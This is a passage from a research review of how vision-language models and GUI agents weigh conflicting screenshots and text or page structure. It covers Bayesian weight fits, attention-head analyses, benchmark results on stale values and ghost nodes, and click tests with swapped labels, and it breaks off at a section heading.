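A high rate of following text can therefore have two quite different causes. The text may simply be easier to read than the image, or the model may have an integration bias towards text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tried to separate the two. They varied the difficulty of a picture and a passage independently, and measured a model's uncertainty about each by the entropy of its answer, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options. They then compared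 the two uncertainties:

```
relative uncertainty = 2 × (text entropy − image entropy) / (text entropy + image entropy)
```

All six models followed the text less often as its uncertainty rose relative to the image's. But they differed in their balance point, the relative uncertainty at which a model follows each source half the time. A balance point of zero means the model has no inherent preference, while a negative one means the text has to be clearer than the image for the model to follow it half the time.

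Qwen2.5-VL had a stronger visual bias than Qwen2-VL, as its more negative balance point showed. Counting how often each model followed the image gave the opposite ranking, because more of the images in this dataset were easy for Qwen2-VL.

### From Bayes' rule to a prediction

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) presented an equation that predicts a model's preference on each question. They assembled 2,765 questions, each with an image that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. The questions cover scanned documents, photographs and real-world scenes, and the passages for the documents and photographs come from Deng and colleagues' benchmark. For example, the passage for "What color is the sky?" describes a gray sky, while the photograph shows a blue one.

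Barua and colleagues blurred each image at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels. They also replaced a share of the words in each passage with random words, in six steps from 0% to 100%. They tested four open-weight models, each with at least 3 billion parameters, on all 36 combinations for every question.

They compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two candidates instead of counting its answers. The odds of "gray" are its probability divided by that of "blue", and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are zero when both answers are equally probable, positive when the text's answer is more probable, and negative when the image's answer is more probable.

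The equation starts from Bayes' rule. If t is the passage and v is the image, the odds after reading both are the prior odds multiplied by how much better "gray" explains the two sources than "blue" does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

```
log [P(gray | t, v) / P(blue | t, v)]
   = log [P(t, v | gray) / P(t, v | blue)] + log [P(gray) / P(blue)]
```

Next comes an assumption called conditional independence. It says that once the true colour of the sky is fixed, the wording of the passage carries no further information about the image. The probability of seeing both sources is then the product of two separate probabilities, P(t | gray) × P(v | gray), and likewise for blue. The logarithm splits that product as well:

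```
   = log [P(t | gray) / P(t | blue)]     text evidence
   + log [P(v | gray) / P(v | blue)]     image evidence
   + log [P(gray) / P(blue)]             prior
```

Researchers can infer the two evidence terms, which they cannot observe directly, by querying the model with one source or none. The answer with neither source gives the prior. The answer with only the passage gives the text evidence plus the prior, so subtracting the prior leaves the text evidence. The same subtraction works for the image. Adding the two single-source answers without subtracting the prior would count it twice.

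An ideal observer whose sources were independent would simply add the three terms. To allow for bias, Barua and colleagues gave each source a weight:

```
joint log-odds = text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence + prior
```

The evidence terms change with every question and every level of blur, while the weights stay fixed for a given model and dataset. If the text weight is higher than the image weight, the model has an integration bias towards text. The weights do not have to change when a source becomes less reliable, as they do in the inverse-variance rule for estimating sizes and positions. A badly blurred image hardly favours either answer, so its evidence term is already close to zero.

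Suppose the text evidence is 3, the image evidence is −1.5 and the prior is 0, with a text weight of 0.6 and an image weight of 1. The joint log-odds are 0.6 × 3 − 1 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the probability of the text's answer is 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or 0.57. The text's answer is more likely even though the model gives the image more weight, because the text evidence is twice as strong. With equal weights of 1, the probability of the text's answer would be 0.82.

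### How well the equation predicts

Barua and colleagues tested their formula on conditions not used to fit it, because a flexible enough formula can fit almost any data. They estimated the two weights from the 11 conditions in which at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the model's preferences on a separate set of questions in the other 25 conditions, where both sources were degraded.

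They compared the equation with two simpler rules. The first follows only the source the model is more confident about. The second adds the evidence from both sources, with both weights fixed at 1. The table gives R², the share of the variation in joint log-odds that each rule explains, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | More confident source only | Both weights fixed at 1 | Two fitted weights |
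|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The rule of using only the more confident source fails, which shows that the less confident source also affects the result. In the worked example, that rule would ignore the image and give the text a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.57.

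The blending here happens in the scores, before the model picks an answer, so it can be consistent with Xie and Alanwar's finding that models often copy one cue instead of averaging the two. A model that always picks the likelier answer would say "gray" at log-odds of 0.3 and "blue" at −0.3, so a small change in the evidence could make it switch completely.

More complicated formulas did little better. Adding a term that let the influence of one source depend on the strength of the other raised R² by at most 0.001. A random forest, which can learn almost any pattern in the same three inputs, raised it by at most 0.015 when trained on all 36 conditions. There is therefore little sign that the vision-language models combined the two sources differently when strong text contradicted a strong image. Körding's participants, by contrast, stopped merging a sight and a sound that were too far apart.

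Qwen3.5-4B did not fully follow Bayes' rule, which gives the prior a weight of 1. When Barua and colleagues let that weight vary, the best value for this model was between 0.53 and 0.66.

In a harder test of the weights, Barua and colleagues degraded the inputs differently. They blacked out random pixels instead of blurring the image, and they had an AI model rewrite each passage five times, with less and less support for its answer, instead of scrambling words. One passage began with a brand name "clearly visible" on a pair of skis, and its last version mentioned no brand. The old weights predicted the new preferences almost as well as newly fitted ones, with an R² at most 0.021 lower. The weights therefore seem to describe something stable about each model on a given dataset, rather than its reaction to blur.

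### Stronger evidence or a heavier weight

After fitting the weights, Barua and colleagues could explain why a model follows text. For clean images and passages, the two possible causes often have opposite effects. The results are given here as ranges over the three datasets.

| Model | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.36–2.66 | 1.06–1.45 |
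| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44–2.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.41–3.77 | 0.96–1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.86–3.07 | 0.56–0.65 |

Text supplied stronger evidence in every case, partly by design, since the passages state an answer outright while a model has to interpret the image. Yet two of the four models gave text only about 60% of the weight they gave images, so when these two follow the text, that doesn't show that they overweight it.

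Qwen3.5-4B can favor either the text or the image, depending on the dataset. On an average document question, the weighted text evidence adds 2.36 to the log-odds, the weighted image evidence subtracts 2.48, and the prior adds 0.17. The total of 0.05 is nearly a tie, and the model's actual preferences on documents leaned slightly towards the image. On real-world scenes, the text adds 2.27, the image subtracts only 1.17, and the prior subtracts 0.10, for a total of 1.00 and a text probability of 0.73. The ratio of the weights was nearly the same on both datasets. The image evidence changed most and was about half as strong on the scenes.

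The equation also helps explain a result in *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They blurred images for Qwen3-VL-8B until its accuracy from the image alone fell from 85% to 65%. When a contradictory text was present, the same blur cut the share of answers that matched the image from 47% to 3%. Accuracy depends only on which answer is most probable, so it can hide a large loss of evidence. If blur halves the image evidence in the worked example to −0.75, the model still gets the right answer from the image alone, with a probability of 0.68. But with the passage present, the joint log-odds rise from 0.3 to 1.05 and the probability of the text's answer rises to 0.74. A model may therefore follow text that contradicts a screenshot even if it can read the screenshot correctly on its own.

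It appears to be important to measure a model's evidence on each question rather than the quality of the image. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied conflicts between an image and a model's own expectations, such as a picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured the image's clarity by the amount of blur or noise, and the model's expectation by its answer without the image. Clarity and expectation again had separate effects that added up in log-odds. But together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in whether the model followed the image or its expectation, because individual pictures differed so much. These figures can't be compared directly with Barua's R², since a binary outcome is harder to predict than a score. Still, two pictures with the same blur can give a model very different amounts of evidence.

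Vankadaru and DuTell also found that blur affects a model only if it remains after the model processes the image. Some models shrink an image before reading it, which removes most of the blur applied at full size. For three models, the measured effect of clarity was close to zero until the researchers blurred the image at the size the model receives.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Barua and colleagues repeated their test on three larger ones, up to 12 billion parameters, and the equation fitted about as well or better, with an R² of 0.76 to 0.87. The larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 gave text relatively less weight than the smaller ones on all three datasets, while Qwen3.5 barely changed. Vankadaru and DuTell tested three much stronger models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and all three were more likely to follow the image when it was clearer.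 But they did not give these models a contradictory passage, so neither study provides a text weight for a leading model.

The scores are also only a proxy for what a model would write. Barua and colleagues checked them by presenting the two answers as a multiple-choice question and letting the model reason before choosing. They set aside the 20% to 25% of cases in which swapping the option letters changed the model's choice. In the rest, the choice matched the sign of the model's log-odds 75% to 82% of the time. Agreement was lowest when the log-odds were near zero, where a little reasoning could most easily change the outcome.

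Weights estimated on prose may not carry over to agents that read page structure. A passage that says the sky is gray makes a claim in a full sentence, whereas an accessibility tree may contain only a role and a name. Conditional independence is also less plausible for a web page, because the screenshot and the tree come from the same source. If a shop's database holds the wrong price, both will show it, and a model that adds their evidence as if they were independent will be too confident. Researchers could still measure an agent's evidence and weights in the same way.

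### Where inside the model the conflict is settled

Studies of model internals mostly indicate that when a model ignores an image, it has still extracted the answer from it. Hua and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an image and a false caption. After the early layers, the classifiers could recover both the object in the image and the one in the caption, whichever the question asked about. Another classifier could tell whether the image and caption agreed, with almost perfect accuracy by the final layers on most datasets. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models had encoded the visual information even when they answered from a language bias. These results show only that the answer was available, because a classifier can find information that a model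 does not use.

Researchers interfere with a model's attention heads to find out where it uses the information. A model splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or image, and processes them in a stack of layers. The attention heads in each layer move information between tokens.

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a contradictory image and text with an instruction to use one of them, then blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens. Blocking the direct route from the sources to the answer made little difference, but blocking the route from the sources to the instruction did much more damage, especially at the words that named the source to use. In the early layers, the instruction's tokens collected information from both sources, and the answer the researchers could read from those tokens matched the model's final answer no more often than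 chance. In deeper layers, it matched more than 95% of the time.

Vankadaru and DuTell found a similar depth without telling the models which source to use. They ran a model on a normal image and replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a grayscale copy, to see where the loss of colour changed the answer. In all eleven open models, the image's evidence reached the answer's starting position 53% to 74% of the way through the layers. In the nine models they checked, it took about the same route when the image matched the model's expectation. They conclude that models override an image through the same pathway they normally use to read it, not a special one for conflicts.

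Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that in conflicts near a model's balance point, the model's leading answer switched back and forth between the text's and the image's from layer to layer. When one source was much clearer, the model settled on its answer early.

Text can also gain its influence in a model's early layers. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, asked three models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models went along with the false number in 43–64% of cases, and far more often when the picture held more than four objects. Disabling three to ten attention heads cut this to 1–10% without making the models worse at counting. Many of these heads were in the first layer. Two of the models had different vision systems but the same underlying language model, and they shared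 half of their ten most important heads, so the copying probably came from the language model rather than from the parts that connect it to images. However, the false number was part of the user's request, so the models may have been going along with the user as well as with the text.

These early heads don't rule out a decision in the later layers, since a model can bring in the false number early and weigh it against the image afterwards. Some heads do seem to favour one source. In Qwen2.5-VL, Hua and colleagues found one head that pushed answers towards the image, whichever source the question asked about. Multiplying its output by ten cut the model's accuracy at reporting captions on Pascal VOC from 86% to 55%. Another head pushed answers towards captions, and a third helped the model report whichever source the question named.

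Pan and colleagues then showed that a small group of attention heads is enough to control the result. They used ten examples to pick 30 of the more than a thousand heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Shifting the attention of those heads towards the image raised the share of answers that matched it from 47% to 80%, and shifting it towards the text raised the text's share from 42% to 87%. Doing the same with 30 randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Telling the model to answer from the image raised the image's share only to 61%.

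Vankadaru and DuTell had less success when the image conflicted with the model's own expectation. Amplifying the twenty heads that contributed most to the image's answer restored that answer in only 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had overridden it. One possible reason is that an expectation is stored in the model's weights, while a passage is in the input, where a change in attention can directly reduce its influence. Page structure is also in the input, so its influence may be easier to control this way. But Pan and colleagues' method does not determine which source is right, so someone has to specify in advance which one the model should follow.

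## What agents believe when the screenshot and the page structure disagree

In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, published in July 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran a cue-conflict test on real graphical user interfaces (GUIs), using mismatches they collected from live websites. They gave models a screenshot and a page structure that disagreed about one element, and asked what the element was. They call the answer a belief, meaning what the model takes to be on the screen before it acts. They tested clicks separately, because a model can read a screen correctly and still click the wrong thing.

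### One element in six versions

One test item, or probe, uses a page from Multimodal-Mind2Web, a public collection of recorded web tasks. An element on the page reads "Reservations". Zhang and colleagues left the screenshot unchanged but replaced the element's text in the page structure with "Budget Truck", a phrase from elsewhere on the page. The model had to choose between the two phrases, presented in shuffled order, and a program scored its choice by exact match.

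A model that picks "Budget Truck" may have misread the screenshot, so Zhang and colleagues also ran other versions of the probe. The table uses the values from this example, but the results are GPT-5.4's on all 120 probes of the same kind.

| Version | Screenshot | Page structure | GPT-5.4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | Reservations | Reservations | 99% correct |
| Screenshot alone | Reservations | Withheld | 92.5% correct |
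| Structure alone | Withheld | Reservations | 92.5% correct |
| Structure changed | Reservations | Budget Truck | 45% match the screenshot, 55% the structure |
| Screenshot changed | Budget Truck | Reservations | 35% match the screenshot |
| Screenshot redrawn | Reservations, drawn again | Reservations | 100% correct |

When the two channels agreed, having both cut GPT-5.4's errors from nine to one. In the last two rows, the researchers changed the screenshot by drawing new text over the old, then redrew the original words as a control, which confirmed that the drawing itself did no harm. GPT-5.4 still mostly followed the structure when the screenshot was altered, so its preference did not depend on which channel held the altered value. Another version covered the element and withheld the structure to see what a model would guess with no evidence.

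On the conflict probes, GPT-5.4 gave the page structure's value for 66 of 120 elements, a structure-following rate of 0.55. The perception-fusion gap counts only the elements that a model reads correctly from the screenshot alone, which for GPT-5.4 was 111 of the 120. When the conflicting structure was added, it gave the structure's value for about 57 of those 111, a gap of 0.51. The other nine structure answers came from the elements it had misread.

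### What the 735 probes contain

The web-text probes are one of six families. Zhang and colleagues edited the page structure in three of them and used existing mismatches in two more. They included the sixth, which has no mismatch, to detect models that always report elements as missing.

| Family | Probes | How the channels differ |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 120 | Edited: another phrase from the page replaces the element's text |
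| Phone widgets | 50 | Edited: the structure calls an icon, image or switch a text label |
| Desktop graphics | 60 | Edited: the structure calls an icon a text label, or the reverse |
| Live websites | 225 | Unedited: old values, or labels that differ from the visible text |
| Phone ghost nodes | 250 | Unedited: the structure lists an element that should not be visible |
| Visible phone elements | 30 | No mismatch |

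The results exclude some of these probes. Human auditors agreed that the element was absent from the screen in only 114 of the 250 ghost-node candidates. Two annotators could read the right value from the pixels in 182 of the live-website probes; in some of the others, the tickers were too small. That leaves 556 usable probes. All seven models answered the edited ones, but only the four with open weights answered the full set.

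### Seven models on text and icons

All seven models followed the page structure on many web elements that they could read from the screenshot. The intervals in the table account for several probes coming from the same site or task.

| Model | Gap on web text (95% interval) | Structure-following: web text | Phone widgets | Desktop graphics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 (0.42–0.61) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
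| GPT-4o | 0.69 (0.60–0.77) | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.57 (0.47–0.69) | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 (0.17–0.45) | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.71 (0.60–0.84) | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.75 (0.68–0.82) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.45 (0.38–0.57) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

With phone widgets, by contrast, five of the seven models nearly always went by the screenshot when it showed a switch that was listed as a text label in the page structure. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, and OS-Atlas-7B, which its developers trained to act on lists of interface elements. GPT-5.4-nano still identified 94% of the icons correctly from the image alone.

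Zhang and colleagues conclude from OS-Atlas that training a model to use page structure teaches it to trust page structure. That is plausible, but they did not test the model OS-Atlas was built from, so they cannot compare behavior before and after the training. On web text, where the training should presumably have had the same effect, OS-Atlas followed the structure less often than every other model except Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

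The desktop results are less reliable because annotators often disagreed about whether a toolbar button with both a picture and a caption was an icon or a text label. On the 46 probes whose answer both annotators confirmed, GPT-5.4's structure-following rate falls from 0.32 to 0.13 and GPT-4o's from 0.23 to 0.04. These rates imply that GPT-5.4 followed the structure on about 13 of the 14 disputed probes and only 6 of the 46 clear ones. For the two strongest models, most of the apparent error on desktop graphics came from buttons that people also found ambiguous. InternVL3-8B and OS-Atlas-7B still followed the structure on most of the clear probes.

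It's unclear whether larger models do better. Zhang and colleagues found a far wider gap on web text for Qwen3-VL-30B than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and they expect the problem won't simply go away with the next generation of models. But the two Qwen models differ in more than size, and the larger one uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 followed the structure less than the older GPT-4o did. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* has a cleaner comparison, though on a different kind of conflict. When a picture showed an object in an unexpected colour, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 scored the real colour above the expected one on 58% of images, and the 26-billion-parameter version did so on 87%.

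### Mismatches that nobody planted

When researchers write false values into a page, those values may be unrealistically easy or hard for agents to resist. The probes that used unedited pages avoid this problem, and their two results differed sharply.

Labels that only describe an element rarely misled the four open-weight models. When an aria-label or title differed from the visible text, the models gave the label's wording at most 8% of the time. Stale snapshots of the value being asked about, such as a ticker's price, misled them much more often. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the old value on 38% of such probes, OS-Atlas-7B on 45%, Qwen3-VL-30B on 76% and InternVL3-8B on 88%. Each model could read at least 94% of the live-website probes from the screenshot alone. The stale-value rates are rough because they come from only 42 probes on 11 sites, but even the lower bounds of their 95% intervals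 range from 25% to 75%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of value. A descriptive label paraphrases what is on the screen, while a stale price looks like an answer to the question. There may also be a simpler reason. A DOM usually contains an element's visible text alongside its aria-label or title, so in the label cases it may have contained both the right and wrong answers. If so, an agent that reads the accessibility tree could do worse, because an aria-label replaces the visible text there.

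Ghost nodes were the most misleading of all for some models. Here the question was whether the listed element was visible.

| Model | Called the ghost visible | Absence detected from the screenshot alone | Reversed a correct detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

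The last column is the equivalent of the perception-fusion gap. It shows how often a model that had correctly identified from the screenshot that the element was missing reversed its answer after reading the page structure. InternVL3-8B did so in 93% of cases. Qwen3-VL-30B almost never did, although it was among the worst at ignoring stale prices. A model's resistance to one kind of mismatch therefore poorly predicts its resistance to another.

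An accessibility tree entry can be useful even when its element is not visible on the screen. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which describes an agent that reads these trees, reports that Booking.com hides its visible prices from the tree and puts a copy for screen readers in a collapsed element beside each one. An agent that discarded every entry it could not match to the screen might lose these prices. Agents need to treat an entry as evidence of what the page contains, but not as proof that the element is visible.

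### Whether the models had really read the screen

Guessing can explain only a small part of the perception-fusion gap. Calculating the gap relies on the assumption that a model read the screenshot whenever it picked the right phrase, but with two options, a guess would also be right half the time. GPT-5.4's nine errors on web text therefore suggest about nine correct guesses among its 111 correct answers. Even if the model later followed the page structure in all nine of those cases, it also did so in 48 of the other 102, or 47%.

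Zhang and colleagues checked the open-weight models more directly. They cropped the screenshot tightly around the element, so that a model could not infer the answer from the rest of the page, and recalculated the gap using only the probes that the model answered correctly from the crop. Accuracy on the crops was 91% to 93%. The gap hardly narrowed for any model, and it widened from 0.30 to 0.34 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.71 to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-30B. A crop is easier to read than a full page, so this check shows that the models could read the words, but not that they had found them on the full page.

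Zhang and colleagues next looked for the part of the structure that caused the wrong answers. A model receives each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they set the embeddings of the false value to zero wherever they could locate it in the structure and left everything else unchanged. In the example, this blanks out "Budget Truck". They could do this for 41 of the 53 web probes on which the model had followed the structure.

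Blanking the value in the page structure changed 63% of those answers back to match the screenshot. Blanking the same number of randomly chosen tokens changed only 3% back, and blanking a different phrase of the same length changed 2%. The model was therefore taking its answer from specific words in the structure, not just being drawn away from the image by a long block of text.

This single copied value, to which Zhang and colleagues trace the effect, explains only part of it. Once the false value is removed, the screenshot holds the only direct evidence about the element. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could read 86% of these elements from the screenshot alone, yet more than a third of its wrong answers stayed the same after the removal. In InternVL3-8B, blanking the value reversed only 30% of answers, compared with 8% for blanking random tokens. On desktop graphics, blanking the value made almost no difference,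 perhaps because a model can infer an element's type from several parts of its entry.

Copying is also the usual error when the competing text is a retrieved document. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), when the sources conflicted, wrong answers were almost always claims copied from the document. Three of the four models gave the image a slightly larger share of their attention when the document was misleading, so a model can attend more to an image and still repeat the text. Among the conflicting cases, however, answers that followed the text tended to come with less attention to the image.

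Zhang and colleagues also used gradient attribution to estimate how much each part of the input affected the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image had nearly as much effect when the model followed the structure as when it followed the screenshot (attribution scores of 0.028 and 0.034). They conclude that the model processes the visual evidence and then overrides it. The scores alone are weak support for this, because they measure how much the image influenced the answer, not what the model read in it. The crop test is better evidence that the words were readable.

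### Whether following the structure is a mistake

The benchmark treats the screenshot's value as correct, so it counts an answer that follows the page structure as wrong. One could object that nothing indicated this to the model, since the main prompt was neutral about the two channels and a question about an element could reasonably refer to the page's code.

Agent developers also disagree about which channel to trust. *WebFovea* (2026), an agent for live websites, is allowed to use DOM text only to verify a value it has already read from the screenshot. Some sites store digits as unusual characters that only the site's own font displays as the right digits, so the number is correct in the screenshot but not in the DOM. At least one other browser agent is told in its system prompt that the screenshot is the "ground truth". But the agent in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* reads the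 screen through the accessibility tree, even though its developers describe the tree as incomplete and sometimes wrong. A model without such instructions has to guess which convention applies.

GPT-5.4's behaviour broadly fits the reliability rule. It was right 92.5% of the time with the screenshot alone and equally often with the structure alone, so those figures give no reason to prefer either channel, and its structure-following rate of 55% is close to an even split. InternVL3-8B also read the two channels equally well, at 89%, but followed the structure 79% of the time, which looks much more like an integration bias. The comparison is only suggestive, because accuracy is a crude measure of evidence, as Pan and colleagues' blurred images showed. It does show that the perception-fusion gap cannot establish a bias by itself, because the gap does not account for how well a model reads the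 structure.

Zhang and colleagues answer the objection partly with a control in which agents should trust the structure. In 180 probes, they blurred the element until it was unreadable and left the true value in the structure. From the blurred screenshot alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B were right 54% and 59% of the time, not much better than guessing. Adding the structure raised those rates to 95% and 100%. When the structure was false and the screenshot blurred, the models repeated the false value on 84% and 92% of probes, compared with 45% and 72% when the screenshot was clear.

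Both models rely less on the structure when they can see the screen, as they should, but Zhang and colleagues think they still follow it too often. The control supports that view only if the question asks for the value on the screen, which is how people who took the test seem to have understood it. Two annotators saw the screenshot and the structure for 120 probes, and each followed the structure on only 3%. Most of their other errors were abstentions on small, blurry web images.

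The human figure may make the models look worse than they are, because the annotators were asked to pick the on-screen value and so didn't have to decide which source to trust. A fairer comparison would give the model the same hint. Zhang and colleagues tried this on GPT-5.4, along with several other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the model followed the page structure on the web-text probes.

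| Change to the prompt | Structure-following rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Shortened page structure | 0.58 |
| Accessibility-tree format only | 0.54 |
| Screenshot placed first | 0.24 |
| False value deleted, surrounding structure kept | 0.14 |
| Note that the screenshot is the authoritative source | 0.10 |
| Note that the structure may be stale | 0.08 |
| Screenshot withheld | 0.94 |

When GPT-5.4 was told that the screenshot was authoritative, it changed 54 of its 66 structure-based answers to match the screenshot, and its perception-fusion gap fell from 0.51 to 0.05. Much of the original gap may have come from uncertainty about what the question meant. GPT-5.4 still followed the structure 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the annotators on web text, but the annotators saw only 40 of these probes, so their 5% is just two answers.

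The instruction could also have corrected a real bias. A reminder to look at the object would help a person who habitually trusts printed labels, but it would not make the habit reasonable. Smaller models have responded much less to such reminders. When Deng and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image, its preference for text barely changed. GPT-5.4's large response shows that it can use the screenshot when told to, but the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from misunderstanding and how much from bias.

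The effect of order is harder to defend as a reasonable reading of the question. Moving the screenshot ahead of the structure cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 followed the structure from 55% to 24%, although the order is no evidence of which channel is accurate. GPT-5.4 might take the first item to be the main one, but an agent is still unreliable if the price it believes depends on how its developer arranged the prompt. When GPT-5.4 did follow the structure, it at least never reported that its answer came from the screenshot.

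The staleness warning worked slightly better than naming an authority. It gives the model a reason for the disagreement, and the causal models of perception similarly predict that an observer will discount a cue that describes something else. Zhang and colleagues tested these prompt changes only on GPT-5.4 and mostly on edited probes, so it isn't known whether a warning would help the open-weight models with real stale snapshots. Telling a model to trust the screenshot also has much less effect when it has to click an element by its number in a list.

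### Newer models and partial replications

No one else appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on web pages, or a version with the current leading models. The experiment's three closed models are all from OpenAI, which updates the models behind its public names, so those runs may be hard to reproduce. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a September study of computer-use agents for blind people, still lists disagreement between the DOM, the accessibility tree and the screen as future work.

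The closest test uses documents. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested 13 models, including four from Zhang and colleagues' list. They chose questions that a model answered the same way five times in a row from memory. They then gave it one passage as text and another as an image of text, supporting two other answers. This is similar to showing an agent a screenshot of words alongside the page's structure, except that both sources contradict what the model already believes.

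The table gives the share of answers that matched the picture, out of those that followed either the picture or the text. Lee and colleagues counted an answer only if the model gave it in all three attempts. The shares are derived from the image-over-text scores they report for two question collections, ConflictQA and NQ-Swap.

| Model | ConflictQA, picture first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, picture first | NQ-Swap, text first |
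|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 82% | 52% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 40% | 53% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 92% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16% | 87% | 67% | 65% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3% | 79% | 26% | 61% |

The models showed no general preference for text here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the picture in every column, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B swung from 16% to 87% when the order changed. GPT-5.4 shifted towards the picture when the text came first, but on web pages it shifted towards the screenshot when the screenshot came first. Developers therefore can't rely on a simple rule about which channel to put first. Order mattered much less for most of these models on NQ-Swap, which changes only the answer within an otherwise identical passage. That makes it closer than the other collection to a page structure with one false value.

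Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, in *Which Source Wins?*. In one test, they paired a picture of one arithmetic problem with the text of another. In two runs with clean inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna solved the text problem in 66% and 60% of the cases where its answer matched either source. This is similar to GPT-5.4's 55% on web text, though in the arithmetic test neither problem was the right one to solve.

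In the other test, a chart contradicted a written report, and both models favored the chart. Even with the chart slightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in only 3.5% of the answers that matched either source, and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 14.4%. With the phone widgets, models also trusted the picture for something drawn instead of written, but drawn shapes cannot be the whole explanation. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables, six open-weight models still reacted more strongly to damage to the picture than to damage to the report, as they had with charts. Five of the six did the opposite on the arithmetic problems, so the type of task may matter as much as the form of the evidence.

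Both newer models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The chart prompt also stated that the two sources conflicted, whereas an agent on a live page would have to detect the conflict itself.

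## How the form of the action decides which channel an agent follows

Multiple-choice questions test how a model interprets the screen. To act on that interpretation, an agent must also name a target, and its program must turn the name into a click. The way the agent names the target, called the action format, can cause a click on the wrong element even when the model has interpreted the screen correctly.

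Suppose a phone screen has a Save button with a Delete button below it, and the agent receives this list along with the screenshot:

```
[3]  id: btn_a   "Save"     centre (200, 640)
[4]  id: btn_b   "Delete"   centre (200, 720)
```

It can ask for the Save button in four ways:

| Action format | Model's answer | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | (200, 640) | Clicks that point on the screen |
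| Element identifier | btn_a | Finds the element with that identifier |
| Index | 3 | Finds the element numbered 3 in the list |
| Text label | "Save" | Finds the element listed with that text |

An index makes sense only with the list it refers to. In the web agent described in *Prune4Web* (2025), the program looks up the index in a table built from the DOM to find the element's address in the page's code. If an ordinary click on that element fails, the program uses a script to simulate one. The simulated click goes straight to the element, so it can work even on something a person could not see or reach.

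### Clicking with two labels swapped

Zhang and colleagues tested clicks in two live environments. AndroidWorld is an emulated Android phone with its standard apps, and MiniWoB++ is a set of small scripted tasks in a real browser. They built 256 probes from 13 phone screens and 470 from ten kinds of web task. The agent received a screenshot and a numbered list of elements with their text and centre coordinates. It was told a label and had to click the element with that label by giving its number.

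The conflict version swaps the texts of two list entries and leaves the screenshot and all coordinates unchanged. In the example, entry 3 would read "Delete" and entry 4 "Save", but the upper button on the screen would still be Save. An agent asked to click Save should still answer 3. If it goes by the text in the list, it answers 4 and clicks Delete.

The three open-weight models in this test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-30B and InternVL3-8B, clicked the wrong element at most 5% of the time when the labels were true. After the swap, they clicked the wrong element on 91% to 100% of probes, and on 80% to 100% they clicked the one that had the requested label in the list. The swap never turned a wrong click into a right one.

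Zhang and colleagues replayed 36 of the wrong phone taps whose results they could check, and 25 opened the wrong page. In the browser, the models completed 95% to 97% of tasks when the labels were true, but failed 85% to 100% of them when the labels were swapped.

These rates are much higher than the same models' rates on questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the structure's value for 41% of web-text elements, but it clicked the mislabelled element on almost every MiniWoB++ probe. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the web pages were different, but a gap this large suggests that having to answer with a list number itself makes models more likely to follow the structure.

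### One model, four action formats

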